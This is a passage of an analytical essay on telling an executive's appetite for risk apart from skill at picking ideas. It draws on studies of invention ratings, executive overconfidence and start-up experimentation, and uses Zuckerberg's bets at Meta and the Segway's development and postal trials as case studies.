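The Canadian Innovation Centre, in Waterloo, Ontario, offers a cleaner test of skill at picking, because its analysts rated inventions but didn't invest in or run them. Inventors paid a fee (about US$185 in 1995) and filled out a questionnaire. An analyst spent five to seven hours on each idea, scored it on 37 criteria and agreed an overall rating from A to E at a meeting with colleagues. The analysts avoided personal contact with the inventors, so an inventor's charm had little chance to influence the rating.

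Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, telephoned the inventors years later to ask whether they had ever sold the product. Of the 559 ideas rated between 1989 and 1993, 60 (11%) had reached the market. In a second survey, 40 of the 465 ideas rated between 1994 and 2001 had reached the market.

| Rating | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
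|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop it | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: may go ahead, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

About 30% of the ideas rated A, B or C reached the market, compared with less than 4% of those rated D or E. An investor who backed only the first group would have rejected three-quarters of the ideas and still kept 45 of the 60 that reached the market. The ratings also helped to predict profits. Among the ideas that reached the market, the median return was 26% for those rated A or B, −13% for those rated C and −29% for those rated D.

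The analysts did much worse in the later period. About 18% of the ideas they rated favourably reached the market, compared with 7% of the rest. Åstebro and Koehler say the analysts remained accurate because they classified 81% of the later ideas correctly, slightly more than the 79% of the early period. But only 9% of the later ideas reached the market, so an analyst who rejected everything would have been right 91% of the time. The gap between the two groups' success rates is a better measure of how well the analysts distinguished promising ideas from poor ones, and it shrank from about 27 percentage points to 12.

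An inventor who gets a bad rating might give up on a good idea, which would make the rating look accurate. Åstebro and Koehler cite a separate analysis that found only a small effect of this kind. Most inventors' efforts depended on how good their ideas were.

The paper also concludes that the experts were badly calibrated, with forecasts that were too high and too extreme. This conclusion is less convincing, because the analysts gave ratings, not probabilities. Åstebro and Koehler inferred the probabilities from a statistical model of which ideas the analysts rated A, B or C. An analyst who says an idea may go ahead doesn't necessarily think it will probably succeed. The centre's senior analyst had said before seeing any data that he expected fewer than 10% of the ideas to succeed commercially, which is close to the true figure.

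A model that used only four of the criteria (profitability, development risk, how well the product worked, and legal protection) did about as well as the analysts at first, classifying 80.5% of the early ideas correctly. On the later ideas its accuracy fell to 66%, compared with the analysts' 81%. In an earlier study that Åstebro and Koehler describe, 51 experienced venture capitalists predicted the results of young ventures correctly between 17% and 40% of the time, while a formula that gave every factor equal weight was right 60% of the time. A formula has the advantage of always giving identical proposals the same score, but it can't detect when the market has changed.

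### Where skill at picking shows up

People seem to be better at rejecting bad ideas than at choosing among decent ones. In the Canadian data, ideas rated B did slightly better than those rated C in the first period and slightly worse in the second, so the distinction did not help predict which would reach the market. Kerr and colleagues studied the records of a venture capital firm that could barely rank the companies it had funded, but it had already turned down many others.

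A model of careers by March, which Liu and Tsay also describe, helps explain this. Each round of selection removes the weakest candidates, so those who remain are more alike and luck accounts for more of the difference between them. March found some support for the model in the careers of Wisconsin school superintendents, whose chances of moving up or out hardly depended on who they were. Luck may also account for more of the difference between companies that survive an investor's first screening.

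How well experts predict success also depends on the field. Branwen cites research in which experienced entrepreneurs predicted poorly which start-ups would get a product to market, and did little better than chance in industries that don't depend heavily on research and development. A likely reason is that an expert can check whether a new material or machine works, but has much less evidence about whether people will like a new shop or app. A test ride showed that the Segway worked, but not whether people would like it.

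The Canadian analysts had more chances to learn than most investors do. Their centre evaluated more than 13,000 projects in 24 years, with the same senior analyst for most of that time, but they learned the results mainly from newspaper clippings. They judged small inventions, whose makers had typically spent a few thousand dollars, and the products that succeeded took about a year and a half to reach the market. A venture capitalist makes far fewer choices and waits longer for the results, and a founder may make only two or three in a lifetime. Experience can also make judgement worse, as it seems to have done for Berg's circus managers, who judged new acts no better than laypeople did.

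Doerr could therefore reasonably give Kamen's earlier successes some weight, but not much. Kleiner Perkins was used to backing experienced founders, and funded 80 of them in the data Gompers and colleagues used, more than any other firm. But most founders in those data stayed close to what they knew. Of the 262 later ventures by founders who started in biotechnology or healthcare, 77% were in the same field and only three were in consumer products. Kamen's move from infusion pumps to a scooter was so unusual that the averages may not apply to him.

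Even if they did, a good record alone would not have justified the price. Suppose a past success raised the chance of a more than fivefold return, usually 6%, by the same proportion as it raised the chance of going public. Kamen's chance would then have been about 9%. Kleiner Perkins needed at least a 10% chance of an even larger return, unless smaller successes made up the difference.

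## Whether appetite and judgement differ in real executives

Luck affects results so much that a failed bet can't show whether Doerr was too fond of risk or bad at choosing. The betting formula in the first section used separate symbols for appetite and judgement. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate them in real people, but it requires a record of every choice a person faced, including the proposals they turned down.

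Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the 1940s and 1950s, partly to study radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft. If two operators see equally well, the one who reports more of the faint marks will miss fewer aircraft but raise more false alarms. For an executive, judgement is the ability to tell good proposals from bad ones, and appetite determines how good a proposal must look before the executive approves it.

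### Four executives and 100 proposals

Suppose 100 proposals cost $1 million each, and ten are winners while the other 90 return nothing. Four executives consider the same proposals, and the last two columns show each one's net gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| Executive | Winners backed | Losers backed | Net if a winner returns $6 million | Net if a winner returns $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
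| Bold, without judgement | 5 | 45 | −20 | +100 |
| Cautious, without judgement | 1 | 9 | −4 | +20 |
| Bold, with judgement | 9 | 41 | +4 | +220 |
| Cautious, with judgement | 4 | 4 | +16 | +112 |

The bold executive with judgement, for example, spends $50 million. Nine winners at $6 million each bring back $54 million, which leaves $4 million.

The theory measures judgement with a number called d′ ("d prime"):

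d′ = z(share of winners backed) − z(share of losers backed),

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, for instance, and 90% becomes 1.28. The two executives without judgement back winners and losers at the same rate, so their d′ is 0. The bold executive with judgement backs 90% of the winners and 46% of the losers, which gives a d′ of 1.4. The cautious one backs 40% of the winners and 4% of the losers, which also gives about 1.4. They are equally good judges with different thresholds.

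Judgement helps at either threshold. When a winner returns $6 million, judgement is worth $24 million to a bold executive and $20 million to a cautious one. When a winner returns $30 million, judgement is worth $120 million to the bold executive and $92 million to the cautious one.

Boldness helps only if winners pay enough. If a cautious executive with judgement becomes bold, they back five more winners and 37 more losers, at a total cost of $42 million. Those extra bets return $30 million at the lower payoff and $150 million at the higher one. They break even if each winner returns $8.4 million. For an executive without judgement, each proposal has only a 10% chance of success, so winners must return $10 million before any bet is worth making.

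If payoffs are large enough, boldness can make up for having no judgement. When a winner returns more than $42 million, the bold executive who can't tell good proposals from bad ones earns more than the cautious one who can. At Bezos's 100-fold payoff, the bold executive would make $450 million and the cautious one $392 million. This is the strongest argument that companies need boldness more than judgement, though an executive with both would make $850 million.

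A board that compared these executives by success rate could easily promote the wrong one. Half of the bets made by the cautious executive with judgement succeed, compared with 18% of the bold one's, so the bold one looks like a much worse judge. But at the higher payoff, the bold one makes almost twice as much money. To discover that the two judge equally well, the board would have to find out what happened to the proposals they rejected, which most companies don't track.

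The threshold also reflects both appetite and beliefs about the odds, as the size of a single bet does. An executive who insists on a one-in-six chance but thinks every proposal is twice as likely to succeed as it really is will back the same proposals as one who sees the odds accurately and accepts one in 12. To tell them apart, someone has to ask them what they think the odds are.

### Attitudes to risk and optimism

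In *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions*, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013) measured executives' attitudes to risk separately from their optimism. They gave psychological tests to chief executives and chief financial officers in the United States and abroad, and collected about 3,000 responses, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

To compare executives' attitudes to risk with other people's, the researchers used a 1990s study that had asked ordinary Americans about gambles on their own income. In a typical question, you can keep your present job or take an equally good one with an even chance of doubling your income for life or cutting it by a third. Because the question gives the odds, your answer doesn't depend on how optimistic you are. To measure optimism, the researchers asked people how far they agreed with general statements, such as one about expecting the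 best in uncertain times.

Chief executives were much more willing to take risks and much more optimistic than other people of similar age. In the United States, 80% of chief executives counted as very optimistic, compared with 65% of finance chiefs. Only 5% of finance chiefs thought they were more optimistic than their chief executive.

Companies whose chief executives tolerated more risk made more acquisitions, while those with more optimistic chief executives used more short-term debt. Short-term debt makes sense to an optimist, who expects to have no trouble repaying or renewing it. If risk tolerance and optimism were a single trait, they should have gone with the same decisions, so this is some of the better evidence that real executives' appetite for risk differs from their beliefs about the odds.

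An optimist can still rank projects well, however, so optimism isn't the same as poor judgement. The tests show that companies with risk-tolerant executives made more acquisitions, but not whether those executives chose good ones.

The survey also can't show that the executives' attitudes caused the decisions. Graham and colleagues found that fast-growing companies were more likely to have risk-tolerant chief executives, but such companies may prefer to hire them, and executives can learn an attitude on the job. Executives who disliked risk also received more of their pay as salary and less as bonuses, shares and options.

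Appetite for risk may not be a single trait. In *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?*, List and Mason gave chief executives and undergraduates lotteries with a small probability of a large loss. Both groups often departed from expected utility theory, economists' standard account of rational choice under risk. As the extreme outcomes became more likely, the chief executives showed greater aversion to risk. So an executive who would gamble on a new job might still refuse a small chance of a large loss.

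Managers' own accounts of risk fit the threshold model badly. March and Shapira drew mainly on interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives and on a survey of 509 executives in Canada and the United States. They found that these managers distinguished risk-taking from gambling and were "quite insensitive" to estimates of how likely the outcomes were. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's description of Shapira's later book on the subject, executives imagine possible scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. Someone who doesn't think in probabilities can still behave as if they had a threshold, but asking them for its value may be pointless.

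March and Shapira also found that decisions depended heavily on performance targets. A manager slightly short of her target for the year might take a gamble that she would refuse after meeting it. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) argue that executives become bolder when they see signs of their own ability and more timid when they see signs of failure, to a degree that depends on personality. If so, a lucky success can increase an executive's appetite for risk without improving their judgement.

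### Finance chiefs' forecasts

Stock market forecasts are easier to check than executives' opinions of projects. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, used 40 quarterly surveys of American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. Each respondent gave an expected return on the S&P 500 for the next year, a low figure they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

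If the respondents had been well calibrated, the actual return would have fallen between their low and high figures 80% of the time. Across 13,346 forecasts, it did so only 36.3% of the time. Returns fell below the range in 30.5% of cases and above it in 33.2%, so the executives' main problem was overconfidence in both directions, not optimism. Their ranges averaged about 14.5 percentage points wide, compared with 42.2 points for the equivalent range of actual returns since 1950.

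The period included the financial crisis of 2008, which surprised almost everyone. But even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006, the ranges contained the actual return only 59% of the time.

Ben-David and colleagues also checked whether respondents gave narrow ranges because they were bad with numbers. In one survey they asked respondents to work out, without a calculator, how many years $1 would take to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of respondents came within a year of it. Those who answered badly didn't give noticeably narrower ranges.

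Excessive certainty also seems to be fairly stable in individuals. Executives who gave unusually narrow ranges in one survey tended to do so again at least a year later, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation for optimism about returns was 0.40. The response rate was only 5% to 8%, but Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overly certain or optimistic executives were more likely to reply.

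In a follow-up study, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues examined 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. The forecasts were unbiased on average, but their ranges were still far too narrow. Executives widened their ranges after the market surprised them, but not by enough.

Overprecision can look like an appetite for risk. The average respondent saw a one-in-ten chance of a return below −2.7%, but in the historical record one return in ten was below −13.4%. A cautious finance chief might invest only if there is less than a one-in-ten chance of losing more than 5%. If he shared the average respondent's estimate, he would invest, even though the risk exceeds his limit by the historical record. An observer might wrongly conclude that he liked risk.

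Companies whose finance chiefs were more overprecise invested and borrowed more, and where an overprecise chief had recently taken the job, investment rose after they arrived. Ben-David and colleagues don't claim that the finance chiefs caused this. But executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects, so overprecision could plausibly affect real decisions.

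The study is an unusually good test of calibration, one part of judgement, but a weaker test of discrimination. The executives' forecasts of market returns had no detectable predictive power, but most people's wouldn't either, because the stock market is so hard to predict. A finance chief who can't predict next year's share prices might still be excellent at telling a good factory from a bad one.

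### Entrepreneurs who dislike risk

*Entrepreneurial Risk and Market Entry* (Wu and Knott, 2005) reviewed the evidence and found that most studies didn't support the common assumption that people who start companies like risk. In a dozen studies using one psychological test, entrepreneurs avoided risk more than managers did, though a study that asked people what they would pay for a lottery ticket found the opposite. It is puzzling that people who avoid risk would start businesses, because new businesses fail so often. In one sample of American manufacturing plants, 61% closed within five years.

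Wu and Knott argue that founders respond differently to two kinds of uncertainty. Founders dislike not knowing how many customers there will be. But they overrate their own ability, so they don't much mind uncertainty about how well they will run the business. People who dislike risk would then still start companies in industries where ability makes a large difference, because they expect to be among the able ones.

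They tested this with new American banks in all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1984 to 1997. Banking suited the test because regulators collect cost data on every bank. They measured uncertainty about demand by how far a state's demand had deviated from its trend over ten years. They measured uncertainty about ability by how much the state's existing banks differed in efficiency, on the theory that a newcomer has more reason to wonder how well he will do in a state with both very good and very bad banks.

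More new banks opened where existing banks differed more in efficiency, and fewer opened where demand was more volatile. Wu and Knott estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in the spread of efficiency went with about 32% more new banks, and the same increase in volatility with about 13% fewer. The average state got between two and three new banks a year, so each effect amounts to less than one bank a year.

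A founder who isn't overconfident might also prefer a market where banks vary a lot, because she can close and lose only what she put in if she turns out to be a bad banker, but can make money for decades if she turns out to be a good one. Wu and Knott tried to allow for this by including the failure rate and the costs of surviving banks in their model, and they attribute what remains to overconfidence. They didn't ask any founders what they believed, so they inferred both the dislike of risk and the overconfidence from where banks opened.

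Wu and Knott also found, unexpectedly, that more banks opened in states with higher incomes and house prices, where their measures implied that founders gave up more by leaving their jobs. They suggest that these founders had more money to start with. That is reasonable, but state-level data can support many other explanations.

Kamen only partly fits this account. He was very confident in his own ability, as Wu and Knott would expect, but he didn't seem worried about demand. A banker can see from ten years of local records that demand is volatile. Kamen had no such records to worry him, because nobody had ever sold a machine like the Segway.

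### Narcissistic chief executives

Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, came closer to comparing boldness with results. They studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Few executives would agree to take a narcissism test, so the researchers looked for public signs of it: how prominently the chief executive's photograph appeared in the annual report, how prominently press releases featured him or her, how often he or she said "I" and "me" in interviews, and how much more he or she earned than the second-best-paid executive.

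*It's All about Me* reports that companies with more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results were more extreme, with "big wins or big losses", and fluctuated more from year to year. On average, they generally performed no better or worse than other companies.

This is roughly what you would expect if executives differed in appetite but not in judgement. If winners in the earlier example returned $10 million, an executive without judgement would break even on average whether he backed ten proposals or 50, but his results would vary more if he backed 50. But the study doesn't show that the narcissists judged as well as anyone else. They could have been slightly worse at choosing and made up for it in an industry that rewarded bold moves. AMA, a management training organisation, quotes Chatterjee and Hambrick as suspecting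 that narcissists would do harm in "more stable settings".

Narcissism also differs from appetite. Chatterjee and Hambrick define it as an inflated sense of self with a constant need for attention and admiration. A narcissist may make a huge acquisition because he expects to run the new company brilliantly, or because he wants to be on the front page, even if he has no particular liking for risk.

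### What each study measures

The studies cover different parts of the question, and most of them measure confidence rather than skill at choosing.

| Study | Appetite | Confidence | Skill at choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Measured with questions about gambles | Measured as optimism | Not measured |
| Ben-David and colleagues | Not measured | Measured as optimism and width of ranges | Measured for the stock market only |
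| March and Shapira | Managers' own descriptions | Not measured | Not measured |
| Wu and Knott | Inferred from where banks opened | Inferred from where banks opened | Not measured |
| Chatterjee and Hambrick | Inferred from strategy and acquisitions | Measured indirectly, as part of narcissism | Company results only |

Malmendier and Tate's stock-option measure likewise captures confidence, though they also looked at how investors reacted to the resulting takeovers. The Canadian invention ratings and the circus forecasts test skill at picking instead, but nobody measured how much risk the analysts or performers liked to take.

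Bodnaruk and Simonov, in *Loss Averse Preferences, Performance, and Career Success of Institutional Investors*, surveyed mutual fund managers to find out how strongly they disliked losses, and compared the answers with those managers' results. Managers who disliked losses more took less risk of a large fall, but their returns were lower even after adjusting for risk, and they were more likely to lose their jobs.

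If appetite and judgement were unrelated, the cautious managers would have earned lower returns only because they took less risk. Their weaker results suggest that fear of losses made them choose worse investments, much as Rabin and Bazerman argue that worrying about small risks is a mistake. It is also possible that less skilled managers know their limits and reasonably fear losses more. Either way, appetite and judgement seem to be related in fund managers. They are still different things, just as height and weight are different although tall people tend to weigh more.

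Measuring both in executives would take a different kind of study. Before each decision, a researcher would have to ask the executives for each proposal's chance of success. The researcher would also need a test, like the income gambles, of how they choose when they know the odds. The study would then have to follow every proposal for years, including the rejected ones, which could perhaps be judged by what happened when another company tried the same thing. Each executive makes only a few large decisions, so the study would need a lot of executives.

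### Mark Zuckerberg's bets

Another approach is to look at several bets made by the same person. This is difficult with the Segway company, which had nine chief executives by 2009, but Mark Zuckerberg has run Facebook, now called Meta, since he founded it in 2004. He also has the votes to overrule other shareholders. In October 2026 Meta warned that his voting power could fall to about 53%, still a majority, if a proposed Californian tax forced him to sell shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

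In April 2012 Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app, for $1 billion in cash and shares. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue, and venture capitalists had just valued it at $500 million. Zuckerberg negotiated the deal largely by himself over a few days. Instagram brought in $32.4 billion from advertising in 2021, according to a court filing, so it has been one of the most profitable acquisitions ever.

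Facebook's purchase of Instagram looked reckless to many people at the time. The price was more than a quarter of Facebook's revenue in the previous year, but only about 1% of the company's value when it went public a month later. If Instagram had failed, Facebook would have survived easily.

Instagram's success is only partly evidence that Zuckerberg chose well, because he also gave it engineers and one of the world's best systems for selling ads. An independent Instagram might have grown more slowly or earned less. His emails from the time show that he wanted to buy Instagram partly to remove a possible competitor, which would have been worth something to Facebook even if the app had never made money.

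Zuckerberg's bet on the metaverse has gone much worse so far. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014 and renamed itself Meta in 2021, when he said he hoped the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, would reach a billion people within ten years. Meta's hardware division, Reality Labs, had operating losses of about $88 billion from 2019 to 2025.

The division lost another $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Meta expects it to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, which would bring its total losses to around $120 billion. If the bet had a 10% chance of success, success would have to be worth at least $1.2 trillion to justify the spending.

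Zuckerberg told analysts in October that he expected Reality Labs' results to improve from then on and trend "towards profitability", The Straits Times reports. A loss of $15 billion in 2027 would be an improvement, but still far from a profit. The division now also makes smart glasses, so its losses overstate what Meta has spent on virtual worlds. If the glasses become popular, Zuckerberg may have been right that people would wear computers on their faces but wrong about what they would use them for, much as Kamen was right about small electric vehicles but wrong about the Segway.

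The outcome of Zuckerberg's largest bet, on artificial intelligence, is not yet known. Meta expects to make capital investments of between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, more than half of the revenue it expects this year. Much of that will go to data centres. At the third quarter's rate, Meta spends what it paid for Instagram about every two and a half days. The investment also supports Meta's existing apps, so not all of it is a bet on new AI products.

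In Meta's announcement of its third-quarter results, Zuckerberg said, "Our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026). Revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion. Operating income fell 37%, but it would have risen about 11% without a $9.9 billion charge related to an $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all US states. Better AI may well have helped sell advertisements. But Meta spent $2.1 billion more in the quarter than its operations brought in, and nobody yet knows what the data centres will earn over their lifetimes or how fast revenue would have grown without them.

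Zuckerberg's record shows his appetite fairly clearly, because the size of the stakes is public. He has kept making large bets after both a great success and years of heavy losses. One of his bets was excellent and another looks poor, so neither result alone is a good guide to his judgement.

Three bets are far too few to measure that judgement. Suppose Zuckerberg is equally likely to be either of the two bold executives in the table of 100 proposals. Bets succeed 18% of the time for the executive with judgement and 10% of the time for the one without. If Instagram counts as a success and the metaverse as a failure, the chance that Zuckerberg has judgement rises from 50% to 62%. A successful AI bet would raise it to 75%, and a failed one would lower it only to 60%.

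Even those figures are too simple, because they treat the bets as independent when all three depend on the same advertising business, and they don't distinguish a $1 billion purchase from more than $100 billion of spending in a single year. Nobody can calculate Zuckerberg's d′ from them, because they leave out the companies he decided not to buy and the ones that refused to sell, such as Snapchat, which turned down $3 billion from him in 2013.

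## Whether testing before committing improves the choice

Someone who makes only a few enormous bets, as Zuckerberg has, gets few chances to learn from the results. A staged commitment provides more, because a founder or investor releases the money a little at a time and uses what they learned from each payment to decide on the next. Even a founder who is only average at judging ideas can do this, provided he is willing to stop if the results are poor.

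### The order of events

Mike Ferry left Procter & Gamble in October 1999 to become the Segway company's marketing director, according to Hamermesh and Kiron (2004) in *Managing Segways Early Development*, a Harvard Business School case that draws on Steve Kemper's book. Ferry was supposed to work out how people would use the machine, estimate demand and test-market the final versions. But Kamen prohibited any test marketing that might expose the machine to the public, although Ferry insisted that delaying the tests put early sales at risk.

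With no customers to ask, people inside the company disagreed widely about demand. Kamen expected to ship between 200,000 and 500,000 machines in the first year, while his marketing team thought sales would not exceed 150,000. The planned factory could make 480,000 a year, which Kamen may have expected to sell but his marketing team did not.

The Segway factory had been built by December 2001, when Time described it, and testing in real use came later. In early 2002, BikeBiz's *Segways to go on sale to the public by end of the year* reported that the factory was "ready to roll" while mail carriers in Tampa, Florida, were trying out the machine. Commercial production began that April and public orders in November, according to The New York Times' *A Cool Vehicle Draws Stares, but Buyers Are Hanging Back* (2003).

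The most basic research on the Segway came last. Forrest's *New Community Study for Segway* describes a year-long study in Celebration, Florida, of how and when people used their Segways to commute and get around. It began about a month before the first public deliveries, so its results could not be known until customers had been riding for most of a year.

### The postal trials

The US Postal Service was the kind of customer the company most wanted, and it tested the Segway in stages. The company lent it the machines free for the first trials, in Tampa and in Concord, New Hampshire, according to Chavan (2002), in *US Postal Service To Expand Segway Testing*. In Tampa, carriers used them on five "park and loop" routes of about 500 addresses each, where carriers drive to a neighbourhood and deliver part of the mail on foot. The local postmaster planned to compare delivery times with walking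 times and to check safety and physical strain.

The Postal Service then bought 40 machines for a second round in six cities, including Memphis, the Bronx and Chandler, Arizona, to try them in different terrain and weather. Steins (2002), in *Postal Delivery Workers Try Out The Segway*, reported that carriers in San Francisco would spend eight weeks riding the hills of Pacific Heights. The Taipei Times said the price was undisclosed, but at the $8,000 apiece given in HeraldNet's *Much-hyped invention’s a scooter*, 40 machines would have cost $320,000.

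Kamen and the Postal Service wanted different things from these trials. In CNN's *Look at How Mail Will be Delivered By Way of Segway* (2002), a postal official said that a feasibility study was over and that an alpha test and a beta test would follow. Kamen said that he mainly wanted to prove Segways belonged on the country's pavements, and that there was no better place to do so than the Postal Service. He hoped for an endorsement that would help with state legislatures. He already believed Segways raised productivity, and said General Electric was getting double-digit gains in some of its factories.

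USPS's *Environmental Programs*, the Postal Service's own account of 2002, called the initial tests of the Segway "promising" and said testing would continue in 2003. Carriers could take up to 35 pounds of mail at 12.5 miles an hour, and one told National Public Radio that the machine worked great and that he would be sorry to go back to walking his three miles a day.

But the trials didn't show that carriers finished their rounds sooner. Frequent stops may explain this. Three miles takes about an hour to walk and a little over 14 minutes on a Segway at full speed, so a carrier who never stopped would save about 45 minutes, but one who has to stop at house after house saves much less. USPS's *Electric Vehicles in the Postal Service*, by the service's historian, says the service ended its evaluation after a few years. The battery couldn't last a whole route, the machine had too little room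 for mail, and the lack of suspension made the ride rough. In 2008 the service began testing a three-wheeled rival with a trailer and a reported range of 40 miles.

The Postal Service had considered the Segway for only about 13,000 of its 300,000 carriers. Equipping all of them at $8,000 each would have brought in $104 million, more than three times the roughly $30 million that The New Atlantis gives for the company's first-year sales, but the planned factory could have filled the order in ten days. The number of suitable carriers depends mostly on the routes, so Kamen's staff could probably have roughly estimated it in 2000 without showing anyone the machine.

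The Postal Service had tested one British-built electric truck in Cupertino, California, in 1971. It replaced that post office's fleet with about 30 of them in 1973 and was still using them in 1982. In 1980 it ordered 375 electric vehicles from a Florida company. Motor failures and a dispute over the warranty grounded the 231 that arrived less than a year later. By comparison, the service spent only $320,000 to find out that the Segway didn't suit mail carriers.

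Other trials went better. Seattle's water meter readers began testing ten Segways in September 2002, and a city engineer told The New York Times that, compared with a petrol vehicle, the benefits were more than twice the costs. The city planned to buy five more but not a whole fleet. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs reported that police departments were mostly positive too, though some wanted a longer-lasting battery charge and a stronger kickstand.

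### A staged alternative

The company could have run trials like these before it leased a factory. Kemper told Slate that the machine was "held together with duct tape" when he first rode it in 1999, but people could already ride it. Kamen was then spending about $500,000 a month, so he probably had yet to spend most of the $100 million that the Segway eventually cost to develop.

The table shows one possible sequence. The costs and stopping rules are illustrative, and the last column draws on what the company and its customers learned later.

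| Step | Question | Rough cost | Stop if | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask large employers about their workers' rounds, without showing the machine | How many jobs suit it? | $100,000 | Fewer than 100,000 jobs do | It suited about 13,000 mail carriers, not 300,000 |
| Lend 40 prototypes to workers on private sites for three months | Do they keep riding after the novelty fades? | $1 million | Fewer than half still ride daily in the third month | The battery ran down, the kickstand broke and the ride was rough |
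| Offer the same employers more machines at $8,000 | Will they pay? | Very little | They order fewer than 1,000 | Satisfied customers wanted a handful, not a fleet |
| Sell to the public in two similar towns, at $3,000 in one and $5,000 in the other | How many will people buy, and does the price matter? | $3 million | Fewer than one household in 1,000 buys one in a year | Few people had a use for it, even where it was legal |
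| Lease a workshop that can make 10,000 a year | Do orders outrun the workshop? | A fraction of the full factory | Orders stay below capacity | The company needed about 18 months to sell 6,000 |

To meet the officials' forecast of 100,000 first-year sales, roughly one in every 1,000 US households would have had to buy a Segway, or 50 in a town of 50,000 households.

The first four steps cost a little over $4 million. If they had delayed the project by a year, Kamen would have spent another $6 million at his existing rate, unless he had sent some of the engineers back to other projects. The total would still be only about a tenth of the development budget.

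Setting the company's stopping rules before the results come in matters because anyone looking for a reason to go ahead with the Segway would have found several in the early feedback. Nearly all of it was good. Carriers liked the machine, factories reported gains and investors were visibly pleased.

Testing before committing probably wouldn't have killed the Segway. Security firms and tour operators wanted it, and the company might have found them years earlier through a trial on private sites. NCSES's *Case study*, from the US government's science statistics agency, notes that these later customers mostly worked in places like malls and warehouses, where the owner could arrange somewhere to park and charge the machines. A company that had started there, with a workshop making 10,000 machines a year, could have been a modest success.

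### When a test is worth its cost

A test helps only if its result could change the decision. Suppose building the factory and launching the product cost $50 million. Strong demand would bring in $300 million, and weak demand would bring in nothing. A $3 million trial gives a good result 80% of the time when demand is strong and 20% when it is weak.

A founder who thinks there is a 10% chance of strong demand should run the trial. She gains $8 million on average if she runs it and launches only after a good result, compared with an average loss of $20 million if she launches without it.

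A founder who thinks the chance of success is 60% would still put it at 27% after a bad trial result. He needs only 17% to break even, so he would launch whatever the trial showed. He would therefore see the trial as a waste of $3 million, even though he is the founder who needs it most if the true chance is 10%.

Someone as certain as Kamen would have thought market research just as pointless. So staging can't fully replace judgement, because the founder first has to judge that he might be wrong. Investors can insist on a test even when the founder sees no need for one, but Doerr doesn't seem to have had many doubts about demand either.

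### Founders taught to test their ideas

In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment on whether teaching founders to test their ideas improves their decisions. They randomly divided 116 new Italian start-ups into two groups and gave both ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. They also taught the founders in one group to work like scientists, by explaining why their idea should succeed, turning that explanation into falsifiable hypotheses, and testing them rigorously. The founders in the other group used their own intuition to decide how to assess their ideas.

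The researchers then collected data from each start-up 16 times over about a year. The founders who had learned to test hypotheses were more likely to switch to a different idea, and their businesses performed better. They were no more likely than the others to give up in the early stages.

In his book *Think Again*, Adam Grant reports that the scientific group averaged more than $12,000 in revenue over the following year and the other group less than $300. But averages that low mean most of these businesses were hardly selling anything, and a few good sellers can greatly raise a small group's average.

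A larger study in 2024, by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, combined the first trial with three newer ones in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in all. This time, founders with the scientific training were more likely to abandon their ideas. They also tended to make a few radical changes of plan, while other founders made either none or many. The researchers think the training made founders search more efficiently and also made them doubt more, because they realised there were possibilities they hadn't considered.

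The result on closure is the most relevant to Kamen, since quitting or shrinking early would have saved him the most money. It is harder to say whether the founders who quit were right to, because we can't see how their ideas would have done, and some could have succeeded.

The founders also had little in common with Kamen. They were beginners who had signed up for a course, and most could change their plans at little expense. No randomized trial has studied whether testing hypotheses helps famous inventors who, like Kamen, have $88 million of other people's money.

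Data on more established young companies also suggest that testing helps. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022) studied technology start-ups that adopted A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and compares the results. The start-ups' performance improved by 30% to 100% after a year of use. However, the companies were not randomly assigned to use A/B testing, and better-run companies may be more likely to adopt it. A web page is also much easier to change than a vehicle.

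### Kamen's reasons for secrecy and for going alone

Kamen had reasons for distrusting cautious advice. When Baxter asked him to improve its dialysis machine, which weighed more than 180 pounds, he decided to start from scratch. The only two people at DEKA with business degrees advised against it. Kamen replied that they would have told J. P. Morgan not to build a railway to the West Coast because nobody lived there yet. Five years later DEKA had a machine that weighed 22 pounds, and its royalties became the main source of his fortune. But that bet had a customer from the start, since Baxter already knew that patients needed dialysis.

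Kamen also said he made the Segway himself instead of licensing it because there was "no obvious big guy in the Ginger business", as no product like it existed. He had a point, since a partner would have had to build the market too. But looking for one would have been a kind of test, because a manufacturer asked to risk its own money would have wanted to know who the customers were.

Kamen also got a warning from his suppliers, and he didn't heed it. He thought success was almost certain, so he expected them to pay for factories to make the Segway's unusual parts without any promise of how many he would buy. Hamermesh and Kiron report that the suppliers were unreceptive. Unlike the people who enjoyed a test ride, the suppliers had their own money at stake.

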